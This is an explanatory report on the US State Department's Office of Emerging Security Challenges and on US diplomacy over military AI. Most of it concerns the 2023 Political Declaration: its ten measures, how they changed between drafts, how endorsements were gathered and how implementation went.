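# The State Department's Office of Emerging Security Challenges and US diplomacy on military AI

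## What was the Office of Emerging Security Challenges, and what became of it?

The Office of Emerging Security Challenges (ESC) was a policy office in the US State Department. It dealt with security problems largely outside the department's traditional work on nuclear arms treaties: conflict in space, missile defence, cyberattacks between states, the polar regions and, by 2020, the security implications of artificial intelligence. During those years the US government drew up the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that other governments could join, and took part in talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. Public sources usually credit this diplomacy to the department, one of its bureaus or the Pentagon, and seldom to ESC by name.

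ESC sat three levels below the secretary of state. It belonged to the department's arms control bureau, which was the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (AVC) until November 2023 and then the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS) until July 2025. The bureau reported to the under secretary for arms control and international security. In 2019, according to the State Department's *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security* page, that official also supervised separate bureaus for nonproliferation and political-military affairs.

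The fullest public description of the work of the Office of Emerging Security Challenges (ESC) is one paragraph on its State Department web page, archived in December 2020. ESC led the drafting of the department's positions on space security and on missile defence cooperation with allies and partners, and led the department's work on security in the polar regions. It had only "a leading role" on cyber stability and on AI, the last subject in the paragraph, which implies that other offices shared that work. Its work on cyber stability aimed to keep cyber operations from setting off a wider conflict, through cooperation and confidence-building measures (steps such as hotlines or advance notices that make one state's conduct easier for another to read).

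Two efforts in space diplomacy fall within ESC's mission and give an idea of its work, though neither account mentions the office. In July 2020 American and Russian officials met in Vienna to discuss security in outer space. The State Department (2020) hoped to advance norms of responsible behaviour in space and noted that it had already held three meetings of a similar dialogue with China. A senior official of the arms control bureau led the American team, which included people from the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Council staff, along with a Space Force commander. Two years later Eric Desautels, an acting deputy assistant secretary in the same bureau, described a planned US proposal to prohibit deliberate interference with the command-and-control systems of national security satellites (Edwards, 2022, *US Intends to Prevent Interference With C2 Systems of National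 Security Satellites*).

The best evidence of ESC's work on AI is an undated job notice that still used the bureau's older name. In it, the State Department sought several mid-level civil servants for ESC to work on the national security implications of technologies "such as artificial intelligence and quantum sensing". They would help form the department's positions, propose solutions to policy disputes (including risk reduction and arms control measures) and represent the United States on delegations to international meetings. ESC therefore had staff whose work included AI diplomacy, but their number is not public. The department gave neither a staff total nor a director's name in the notice or on the 2020 page.

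### Origins, and an early plan to move the office

Part of ESC's portfolio predates the office's name. In 2009 the State Department's Office of Missile Defense and Space Policy was part of the nonproliferation bureau. It moved in a reorganisation in October 2010, when the department renamed an existing verification bureau AVC, transferred several nonproliferation offices into it and gave it the lead on missile defence and space policy. Robert Golan-Vilella's *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus* describes this as the department's third internal reshuffle of the field in a dozen years. The change affected fewer than 35 employees.

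By February 2013 the missile defence and space office described itself as part of AVC. The tasks the State Department listed for it were narrower and more technical than ESC's would be, and did not include cyber stability, the polar regions or AI. They included negotiations over American missile defence sites in Europe, agreements with Russia on giving notice of missile launches, and diplomacy on military and intelligence uses of space. The department conceded that national policy did not directly link missile defence and space, but it wanted one office to handle both because decisions on one could affect the other.

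ESC existed under its own name by June 2019, and its mission included AI by December 2020. It probably succeeded the older office in some way, since the two covered overlapping subjects and were in the same bureau. It is unclear whether the department renamed the older office or merged it into a new one, and exactly when the department added AI to ESC's mission.

ESC first appears in the record of that June, in a plan to move it. *Cyber Diplomacy* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reports that the department planned to merge ESC's staff with the office of the department's cyber coordinator. The resulting Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies would have had 80 full-time employees and a budget of $20.8 million. The staff total covers the whole proposed bureau, so it gives little indication of ESC's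 own size. Members of Congress objected to the plan. Some had sponsored a rival bill that would have put cyber security, the digital economy and internet freedom in one office, whereas the department wanted a bureau confined to security.

Officials at six other agencies, including the Defense Department, told GAO that they had not known of the plan. On 7 January 2021, less than two weeks before the administration changed, the department announced that the secretary of state had approved the bureau. Three weeks later the bureau still did not exist, and GAO's second review, *Cyber Diplomacy* (2021), concluded that the department had not shown that it used data and evidence to design it. The next administration chose a broader design and established a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022. *GAO identifies State Dept. challenges in addressing international cyber priorities* (Livesay,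 2024) noted that the new bureau's remit covered national security, economic opportunity and American values. ESC stayed in the arms control bureau.

### Who handles military AI, and some terms

The Defense Department, not the State Department, decides which weapons the American military builds and how it uses them. Its main policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, governs how the armed forces develop and field such weapons. The State Department negotiates with other governments, recruits partners and speaks for the country in international forums. In practice the two departments depend on each other, because diplomats cannot promise restraint that the Pentagon has not accepted, and a Pentagon policy becomes an international norm only if someone persuades other states to adopt it.

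Their regular point of contact was the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, never ESC. According to Golan-Vilella, the bureau also handled several conventional weapons issues, such as the treaty banning landmines. Delegations can draw on several agencies at once, as the one in Vienna did.

Much of this diplomacy concerns *autonomous weapon systems*, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. For decades, some warships have carried guns that can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles by themselves, because a human operator would be too slow. Many governments worry about such functions spreading to weapons that search for and attack people or vehicles over wide areas, where civilians may be present.

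*International humanitarian law*, also called the law of armed conflict, already applies to any such weapon. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. It forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and it requires commanders to take feasible precautions. States disagree over whether these rules are enough for autonomous weapons or new ones are needed.

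The main forum for that disagreement is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons through separate protocols, including one that bans lasers designed to blind. A Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2017. The CCW works by consensus, which keeps the major military powers in the talks and lets any participating state block a proposal by formally objecting.

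A *political declaration* avoids this obstacle but creates no legal duty. A treaty binds its parties in international law, and under the US Constitution a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify one. Governments can write a declaration in months and join it with a letter or an announcement, and a later government can disregard it without breaking the law. Its effect depends on reputation, habit, and whether the states that joined keep working on it, so it matters which office, if any, is responsible for that work.

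### Renaming, merger and the Bureau of Emerging Threats

On 13 November 2023 AVC became ADS. The official announcement, quoted in Global Security Review's *The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance Has Been Renamed*, gave the bureau key responsibilities for security problems arising from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, and tasked it with promoting norms of responsible behaviour in space, in cyberspace and with AI. The whole bureau's mission now covered nearly all of ESC's portfolio. The new name dropped "verification and compliance" after several treaties had been suspended or had collapsed, leaving less to verify.

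The arrangement lasted twenty months, until Secretary of State Marco Rubio's reorganisation of the department merged ADS and the nonproliferation bureau into a Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN) in July 2025. The department had combined arms control and nonproliferation once before, in 2005, and moved arms control out again in 2010. The Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* cites current and former officials who expected the latest merger to reduce the government's capacity for this kind of work.

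Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno (2026) took the opposite view that March in his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*. He said the two old bureaus had often been at odds and that their work was now integrated. The successes he credited to ACN were mostly civil nuclear agreements, visa denials and blocked shipments. These are a fair answer to doubts about nonproliferation work, but they have little bearing on whether the department kept its capacity to negotiate over new technologies.

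The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), which laid out the reorganisation for Congress, proposed moving ESC intact to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET) rather than to ACN, along with three offices from the cyber and digital bureau. ET would have dedicated teams for "lethal autonomous weapons, AI, the militarization of space, and engineered bioweapons". The plan essentially revived the pairing of ESC with cyber staff, under the arms control under secretary, that the department had failed to carry out in 2019. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, found the new bureau's precise role unclear that June, but thought that aligning the department's work on these technologies should make it more effective.

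Few details followed until March 2026, when the department formally launched ET. Officials named Iran, China, Russia, North Korea and foreign terrorist organisations as its main concerns, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. Computer Weekly reported that ET had five offices and was headed by Anny Vu, a career diplomat who had recently run the US embassy in Beijing as chargé d'affaires. The Pulse of NH, a local news site that carried the ABC report, listed all five offices, beginning with an Office of Cybersecurity, and none was called Emerging Security Challenges. The name disappeared at some point between the plan and the launch. The office's staff may well have moved to ET as intended, but neither the notification nor DiNanno's testimony confirms whether they did.

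The subjects, at least, largely survived. The table sets ESC's mission of December 2020 beside ET's remit as DiNanno described it.

| Subject | ESC, 2020 | Bureau of Emerging Threats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Space security among allies and partners | Countering adversaries' weaponisation of space and China's use of space infrastructure in third countries; pressing allies to invest more |
| Missile defence | Cooperation with allies and partners | Not mentioned |
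| Cyber | Stability through cooperation and confidence-building measures | Disrupting and degrading adversaries' cyber aggression |
| Polar regions | Lead on security | Inspection of China's Zhongshan station in Antarctica, the first by the US since 2012 |
| AI | A leading role on national security implications | Reducing AI-related threats, promoting American AI security as the world standard and imposing costs on adversaries who misuse AI |
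| Undersea | Not mentioned | Protecting cables and pipelines |

The purpose changed more than the list of topics did. ESC's page mentions cooperation twice and never mentions adversaries. DiNanno's account of ET starts with adversaries and presents allies chiefly as partners who should carry more of the burden. Some of that contrast comes from the occasion, since an under secretary defending a reorganisation before senators has reason to stress threats. But a routine State Department job notice also defined ET's task as responding to challenges "from adversary use of new technologies". A declaration on responsible military AI fits awkwardly within that task, because it asks the United States and its friends to accept limits on their own conduct.

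DiNanno knew the older portfolio well, having overseen missile defence and outer space policy as a deputy assistant secretary in AVC, according to *Thomas G. DiNanno*, a biography published by the Estonian defence institute ICDS. Yet his 21 pages of testimony mentioned neither the Political Declaration nor the CCW. The 2025 notification came closest to assigning the work when it planned a team for lethal autonomous weapons in ET, but the plan named no forum or agreement. ACN kept three offices for arms control, verification and deterrence, and Political-Military Affairs kept its link to the Pentagon, so either could also have a claim to the work. The department has not publicly identified which office is now responsible for the declaration or the CCW talks in Geneva.

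## What does the 2023 Political Declaration ask of states, and who wrote it?

It is hard to trace the declaration's authorship to one office, or to tell which office is responsible for it now. The State Department released the first version on 16 February 2023 at REAIM, a summit on responsible AI in the military domain that the Netherlands and South Korea organised in The Hague. The State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) carried the name of the arms control bureau. A revised version, the one other governments have joined, followed that November.

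Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, has given the fullest account of the declaration by someone who worked on it. He wrote the commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) with Chris Jenks, an army legal adviser who had no part in the drafting. They credit the text to civilians and military officers in the Defense and State departments, "along with allies and partners". In an interview published as CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Michael Horowitz, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, also called the text a collaboration across the US government.

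None of these accounts mentions ESC or anyone on its staff. ESC belonged to the bureau that issued the declaration and had a leading role on AI in 2020, so its staff may well have worked on it. But there is no public evidence of what they contributed or whether they led the drafting. The State Department officials who explained the declaration in public, Assistant Secretary Mallory Stewart and her principal deputy, Paul Dean, spoke for the whole bureau.

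The origin of the ideas is much clearer. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, which say AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO published a similar list in 2021. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, describes the declaration as an international version of these texts. The Pentagon also reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, three weeks before the summit.

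### From twelve practices to ten measures

The February version contained twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* set out in full. The November version, which Japan's foreign ministry posted as the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures, lettered A to J. Negotiators deleted the practice on nuclear weapons, moved the one on further discussions into a separate list of commitments, and kept each of the other ten as its own measure, with edits.

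| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles (A) | Adopt, publish and implement principles for military AI | Adopt and implement "these principles"; "publish" removed |
| Law (B) | "Effective steps", such as legal reviews, so that AI is used only in line with the law | "Appropriate steps"; "only" removed; states should also consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Senior oversight (C) | Senior officials oversee all AI with high-consequence applications | Senior officials oversee it "effectively and appropriately"; "all" removed |
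| Bias (D) | "Deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias | "Proactive steps" |
| Care (E) | Appropriate care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care; human judgment removed |
| Auditability (F) | Auditable methods, data, design and documentation | Also transparent, but specifically to the state's own relevant defence personnel |
| Training (G) | Users and approvers understand the system's limits | Training should also reduce automation bias |
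| Defined uses (H) | Explicit, well-defined uses | Unchanged |
| Testing (I) | Rigorous testing; a monitoring process for systems that keep learning | Same testing; monitoring is now one example of a method |
| Safeguards (J) | Build in the ability to detect unintended consequences and to shut systems down | "Appropriate safeguards", with those abilities as examples |
| Nuclear weapons | Keep human control | Removed |
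| Further discussions | Continue them, and consider exports of military AI | Moved to the commitments; exports removed |

In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, attributes most of the edits to haggling over individual words as the United States sought other governments' agreement. Depp considers every change except the nuclear one either an improvement or exceedingly minor. One improvement was the addition of automation bias, a specific and well-known danger. The November preamble also extended the duty to obey international law from armed conflict to all military use of AI.

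Other edits weakened the text more than Depp acknowledged. Under the February version, states were to design their systems so that operators could shut them down, but the November version lists a shutdown function only as an example of a suitable safeguard. The deletion of "appropriate levels of human judgment" from measure E is stranger, because it is the central phrase of the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons. Measure G still includes human judgment as a purpose of training, but states no longer commit directly to ensuring an appropriate level of it. Steene and Jenks do not explain the deletion. Depp also wrote, mistakenly, that negotiators had abandoned the promise of continued discussions, which is among the November commitments.

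### The missing nuclear clause

In February the United States had proposed that states keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called this a central proposal of the declaration. DefenseScoop reported that Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, singled it out for praise.

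According to Depp, an outside analyst, the clause was dropped because many of the governments that signed were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons, since they thought this would legitimise the weapons. Steene and Jenks, who comment on the text measure by measure, do not mention the clause. Depp's explanation is still plausible, because most of the governments the United States wanted to sign had no nuclear weapons and some object to them on principle.

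The deletion did not change American policy. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in August 2022, in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In its Nuclear Posture Review that October, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until a person authorises it. The clause also would not have applied to the nuclear powers that most concerned Washington. As of early 2024, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel had not endorsed the declaration.

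American diplomats pursued the commitment in other ways. Dean said in May 2024 that the United States would welcome a statement from China and Russia like the one it had made with Britain and France. In September, the non-binding Blueprint for Action from the second REAIM summit, in Seoul, included nearly identical wording, but China did not sign it, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). In November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met and agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control.

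The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that Congress wrote a version of the pledge into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The Trump administration repeated it in May 2026, in a report for that year's NPT review conference. Russia told the same conference that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control.

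Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the 2022 wording also covers the actions that inform it. Suppose an AI system reads radar data and reports incoming missiles to a president, who alone decides whether to retaliate. This would keep the Biden-Xi promise even if no human checked the warning. The 2022 wording would also require people to be involved in producing the warning. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions of how militaries may use AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, observes that efforts to govern AI in nuclear command have centred on this one principle even as the technology has advanced.

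### What the ten measures require

The declaration applies to "military AI capabilities", a category far broader than weapons. According to Steene and Jenks, it includes software that supports commanders' decisions, analyses intelligence, runs payroll or helps to choose whom to promote. The drafters defined AI broadly, as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. They described autonomy as a spectrum involving systems that operate without further human intervention once activated. They did not define "autonomous weapon", a term still disputed inside the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wrote that "no one can agree" on what it means.

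Under Measure A, states should make sure that their armed forces put the principles into practice. Under Measure B, they should take appropriate steps to keep their use of AI within international law, and humanitarian law in particular. The only step the measure names is a legal review, in which lawyers check whether forces can use a system lawfully. Steene and Jenks add training in the law of armed conflict and channels for reporting violations. Under Measure B, states should also consider how AI could protect civilians more than the law requires.

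Under measure C, senior officials must oversee AI with high-consequence applications, whether or not it is a weapon. Steene and Jenks give the review process in Directive 3000.09 as an example. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system needs approval before formal development and again before the military fields it. Horowitz said that several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, which he called "a huge bureaucratic lift". Some systems are exempt, such as those that defend a base against many missiles at once, and the directive doesn't ban any weapon outright. Measure C is looser than the directive because it doesn't specify the officials' rank or when they must act, and it doesn't define "high-consequence".

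Measures D and E cover bias and care respectively, and both derive from the 2020 principles, in which the Department of Defense promised to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" and to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The word *unintended* matters because militaries build some preferences into software on purpose. Steene and Jenks give the example of a tool for screening candidates for promotion that favours air defence officers or people with language skills. They also defend the word "minimize", arguing that no one can eliminate unintended bias completely. Measure E makes care the duty of *relevant* personnel, since the people who develop a system are seldom those who operate it.

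Under measure F, a state's own defence personnel should be able to understand and audit how developers built a system, including the data they used. This is close to the Pentagon's "traceable" principle, which calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies", as quoted in *Taming the Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University. Steene and Jenks state explicitly that F gives no such access to anyone outside the defence establishment. Under measure G, people who use AI or approve its use need enough training to judge when to rely on a system and to resist *automation bias*, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking about it.

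Measures H and I are linked, because a military can test a system properly only if it has specified what the system is for. Measure H calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", and Measure I calls for "appropriate and rigorous" testing within those uses throughout the system's life. Measure I also asks states to make sure that software that keeps learning after deployment does not lose critical safety features. The phrase "explicit, well-defined uses" was already in the Pentagon's 2020 principles, as The Next Web (2020) reported. Another source for the testing measure is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires rigorous verification of hardware and software and realistic trials of weapons with autonomous functions.

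Under the last measure, J, states should have appropriate safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The 2020 principles contained the same idea, which The Next Web dismissed as "little more than adding an off switch". Steene and Jenks show that it can involve more than that, citing space-launch rockets on which AI monitors the flight and triggers self-destruction if something goes wrong, faster than a person could.

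The verb changes after measure J. States "should" take the ten measures, but endorsing states "will" carry out six commitments. They will:

- implement the measures;
- announce their commitment and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing it;
- support other efforts towards responsible and lawful use;
- continue discussions with one another;
- promote the measures' implementation, and refine or add to them;
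- promote the measures to other governments, without prejudice to talks elsewhere.

None of this is legally binding. The second commitment partly makes up for the removal of "publish" from measure A, although each government decides how much information is appropriate to release.

### An illustration: a ship-tracking tool that becomes a targeting tool

The following case is invented, but American officials have described the risk it illustrates. Asked about maritime surveillance in the Indo-Pacific, Dean warned against buying an AI application and using it for a purpose it wasn't designed for, in the State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). Stewart made a similar point about militaries that move an AI system to a new setting without changing it, in the Arms Control Today interview *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024).

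Suppose a navy buys software that combines radar, satellite images and ships' radio signals to flag vessels behaving oddly. It works well, and when it is wrong, a patrol boat makes a wasted trip. Two years later a conflict begins, and commanders start using its list of flagged vessels to nominate missile targets. The software has not changed, but an error could now kill the crew of a fishing boat.

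Measure H applies first because nominating targets is a new use. The navy should define that use explicitly and have engineers adapt the software to it. The earlier tests show only that the tool is good at finding ships worth a closer look, so measure I calls for new tests of whether it can tell military vessels from civilian ones in wartime conditions, which might include jamming and false signals. These tests should be stricter than the earlier ones because the consequences of failure are worse. Under measure F, the navy's auditors would need to see the training data and design records, which could be awkward if the seller regards them as trade secrets.

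The change of use also means that lawyers should examine, under B, whether forces can use the tool while still distinguishing civilians and taking feasible precautions. Under D, the navy should look for unintended bias. For example, if small fishing boats often sail without transponders, software that treats a missing signal as suspicious will flag them too often. Under G, operators who learned to send a patrol boat at every alert would need retraining, as would the commanders who approve strikes, and E requires all of them to take care. Under J, the navy might limit where the tool can nominate targets and give operators a quick way to suspend it.

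The declaration's wording might not require senior oversight of the new use. The use is plainly high-consequence, but measure C covers development and deployment, not use, as Steene and Jenks confirm. A navy could argue that it deployed the tool two years earlier and has only found another use for it. Endorsing states would serve the measure's purpose better by treating such a change as a new deployment. Directive 3000.09 probably would not require senior review in the American case either, because that review is for autonomous weapon systems and here a person still chooses whether to fire. The declaration's other measures still apply, which is an advantage of its wider scope.

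### Who judges what is appropriate

In this example the navy would decide for itself whether its tests, training and safeguards were adequate, which is the main weakness of the declaration. Several measures use the word "appropriate" without defining it, no outside body checks compliance, and foreign governments have no right to conduct audits. A government could run one brief trial, describe it as appropriate and rigorous, and remain an endorsing state.

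Human Rights Watch (2023) made a related criticism of Directive 3000.09, saying the Pentagon had missed a chance to clarify the ambiguous phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Dropping that phrase from the declaration removed the ambiguity but did not supply a clearer standard. In *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), the Arms Control Association had already judged the February version a positive signal but an inadequate response to autonomous weapons.

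Steene and Jenks defend the flexible wording by arguing that testing should be more rigorous, and safeguards more stringent, where failure would do more damage. Horowitz supports their argument when he describes many uses of military AI as back-office work, such as gathering the files that army promotion boards read. Dean similarly argued for general rules that states can apply to many kinds of technology as their militaries adopt them.

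This is a good argument against a single standard for every system, since tests strict enough for a missile would be excessive for payroll software, but it is a weaker one against fixed minimums for the most dangerous uses. Measure C already separates out high-consequence applications, and the drafters could have specified there who must approve such systems and when, as the Pentagon does for its own autonomous weapons.

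## How were endorsements gathered, and has the declaration changed what states do?

Each government judges its own compliance, so the declaration could change military practice only through what states did after joining. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, and the United States had hosted one large meeting and helped to set up three working groups. Little public activity followed. In February 2026, the United States declined to sign a similar text that many other endorsers supported. Accounts of the campaign credit the State and Defense departments, and none mentions ESC.

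### From one government to 58

The United States launched the declaration as its own text. The main product of the first REAIM summit, in February 2023, was a separate "call to action", which both the United States and China signed, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary for arms control, invited "all states" at the summit to join the American declaration, IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* reported. Few did at first, and Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, gives this as the reason for the declaration's revision that November.

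The revised text attracted governments quickly. Steene and Jenks count 32 on 1 November 2023, the day Vice President Kamala Harris called on states to join in a speech in London. Sources differ on how many had joined by 13 November, when the State Department launched the implementation phase. The department's launch statement, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, named 45 governments besides the United States, for a total of 46. The South China Morning Post reported 45, leaving out the United States. A few days later the Pentagon gave a figure of 47, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. One more state had probably joined by then, though Vergun does not name it.

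Horowitz put the number of endorsing states at 51 in January 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024). The number reached 54 at the first plenary that March, including one state that joined during the meeting, according to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI in the Military* (2024). The latest available count, which Palayer and Bruun took from the State Department's website, is 58 at the end of December 2024. The campaign had slowed well before the change of administration, gaining 22 states in the five months to March 2024 and only four in the following nine.

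### How the United States recruited, and who stayed out

American officials wanted a group that did not look like a military alliance. At the State Department's May 2024 briefing, Paul Dean described a recent trip to Singapore, which had already endorsed the declaration, and Vietnam, which had not been among the November endorsers. When a journalist asked how Washington decided which countries in the region to approach first, Dean gave no ranking but said the endorsers "by design" included states from every UN regional group and at different stages of adopting military AI.

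The claim is accurate, but it makes the early support sound more geographically diverse than it was. Of the 45 governments that the State Department named in November 2023, 28 were NATO allies and most of the others were European. Four were African (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco), and none was Latin American, although the Dominican Republic had joined by the following March. The geographic spread later improved somewhat. In October 2024, DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) listed Panama, Ethiopia, Israel, Ukraine and New Zealand among the newer endorsers.

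The United States offered states with little military AI help with policy. Officials would share practices and training so that governments could set rules before they bought systems. Dean said the work was not meant to build "any specific technical capacity". A State Department official told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that even the invitation to the plenary had been useful, because each government had to work out which of its agencies dealt with the subject and whom to send. The official hoped for annual conferences, each hosted by a different endorsing state, with workshops and war games in between.

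China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, India and most Arab and Muslim-majority countries did not endorse the declaration. Neither China nor Russia seems to have publicly explained its decision in detail, but both have given their views on closely related initiatives. At the 2023 summit, China recommended working through the United Nations, Reuters reported. Russia opposed a 2024 UN resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. According to Palayer and Bruun, Russia argued that the resolution would fragment existing talks and pre-empt future rules, used unclear terms and criteria not found in international law, and reflected the views of a group that was not inclusive. Most of these objections would apply equally to the US declaration, which other governments could join but had not negotiated in a UN body.

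India's reasons are less clear. It attended the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse the outcome there either.

Others share Russia's complaint about fragmentation. The UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI recorded the view that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could undermine more inclusive efforts. The State Department official who spoke to Breaking Defense said that the United States was not trying to bypass the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The official argued that disagreement in those talks was likely to continue and should not prevent progress elsewhere. Dean said that the group was open to constructive contributions from any country, including China.

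### The 2024 plenary and its working groups

The endorsing states met on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. The university counted 161 representatives from 60 countries, some online. They came from 46 of the 54 endorsing governments and from 14 countries that attended as observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The talks were closed to the public. Mallory Stewart, whose bureau ran the State Department's side of the work, valued them as a place where governments could discuss practical difficulties.

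The agenda relied heavily on American experience. Matthew Kuan Johnson, a Pentagon official, took delegates through the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide to applying ethical principles, published the previous November. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands briefed delegates on their own policies. According to the University of Maryland account, unintended bias was a recurring theme, since skewed data could lead a military system to mistake civilians for combatants.

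Delegates then divided the declaration's measures among three working groups, which were to spend a year on the details.

| Working group | Chairs | Subjects, with the declaration's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, testing and safeguards (H, I, J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Appropriate care, auditable documentation and training (E, F, G) |
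| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior oversight and bias (B, C, D) |

The United States chose the most technical subjects because, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense, it had a "particular comparative advantage" there. Austria's role was more surprising because it also leads the diplomatic campaign for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Its participation suggests that at least one supporter of a treaty did not see the declaration as a substitute for one.

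Palayer and Bruun describe the groups' tasks as holding technical exchanges, sharing good practice and developing technical standards. None of the groups appears to have published a standard, a guide or a report. They were due to present their findings at a second plenary in 2025, at a location still to be decided. That meeting does not appear to have happened. Officials could have met privately, but that seems less likely because the department announced the first plenary and gave interviews about it.

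### Evidence of implementation

Madeline Mortelmans, then an acting assistant secretary of defense, said after the plenary that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper" and was about what states do in practice. There is little public evidence of that practice. Despite the commitment to release information on implementation, no government appears to have published a measure-by-measure account. The South Korean, Ukrainian and Dutch briefings show that some governments had policies to describe, but they took place behind closed doors and their contents are not public.

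The United States has published the most, including its ethical principles, Directive 3000.09 and the toolkit. These documents are good evidence of American practice but not of the declaration's effect, because the principles and the directive came before the declaration and the Pentagon developed the toolkit for its own officials.

A better test is whether other militaries adopted something new. In October 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said that allies and partners were using the Pentagon's guidelines and toolkits, DefenseScoop reported. She named no countries and did not say the declaration had prompted this. At the same event Paul Robards, an Australian defense official, said Australia supported such commitments as a way to build trust with partners and allies. Building trust is a sensible reason to join, but it does not require a military to change how it tests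 or buys anything.

The State Department official described, before the plenary, ministries having to decide who was responsible for military AI. That effect is modest but believable, and it would have mattered most in small states that had no policy. There is no public example of an endorsing state that redesigned a system, added a test or changed its training because of the declaration.

### Silence since January 2025

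The Trump administration does not appear to have publicly reaffirmed the declaration or withdrawn from it. Withdrawing would signal to other governments that the United States no longer accepted the measures. Without a withdrawal, the American endorsement stands, and the Pentagon can follow similar practices under its own policies whether or not diplomats mention the declaration. But the joint work needed an organiser, and no other government is publicly known to have taken over from the United States, which had convened the only plenary and co-chaired a working group.

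The UN secretary-general's June 2025 report still listed the declaration as an American-led initiative, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a SIPRI chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026). In December 2025 the United States voted against a second UN resolution on military AI from the Netherlands and South Korea. The General Assembly adopted the resolution, which set up three days of informal talks in Geneva, by 167 votes to five. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it, whereas only North Korea and Russia had opposed the 2024 version.

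The United States also voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons that month, after supporting one a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration, rising geopolitical tension and objections to the wording all probably contributed. The votes are weak evidence that the United States changed its mind about the declaration's ten measures, because a government could oppose both resolutions out of dislike for UN processes and still accept the declaration.

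The third REAIM summit is better evidence, because the first two had been favorable settings for American diplomacy. It took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, after being postponed from the previous September. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, contained 20 non-binding principles. The Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) lists among them human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, robust testing and training for operators. Much of this resembles the American declaration.

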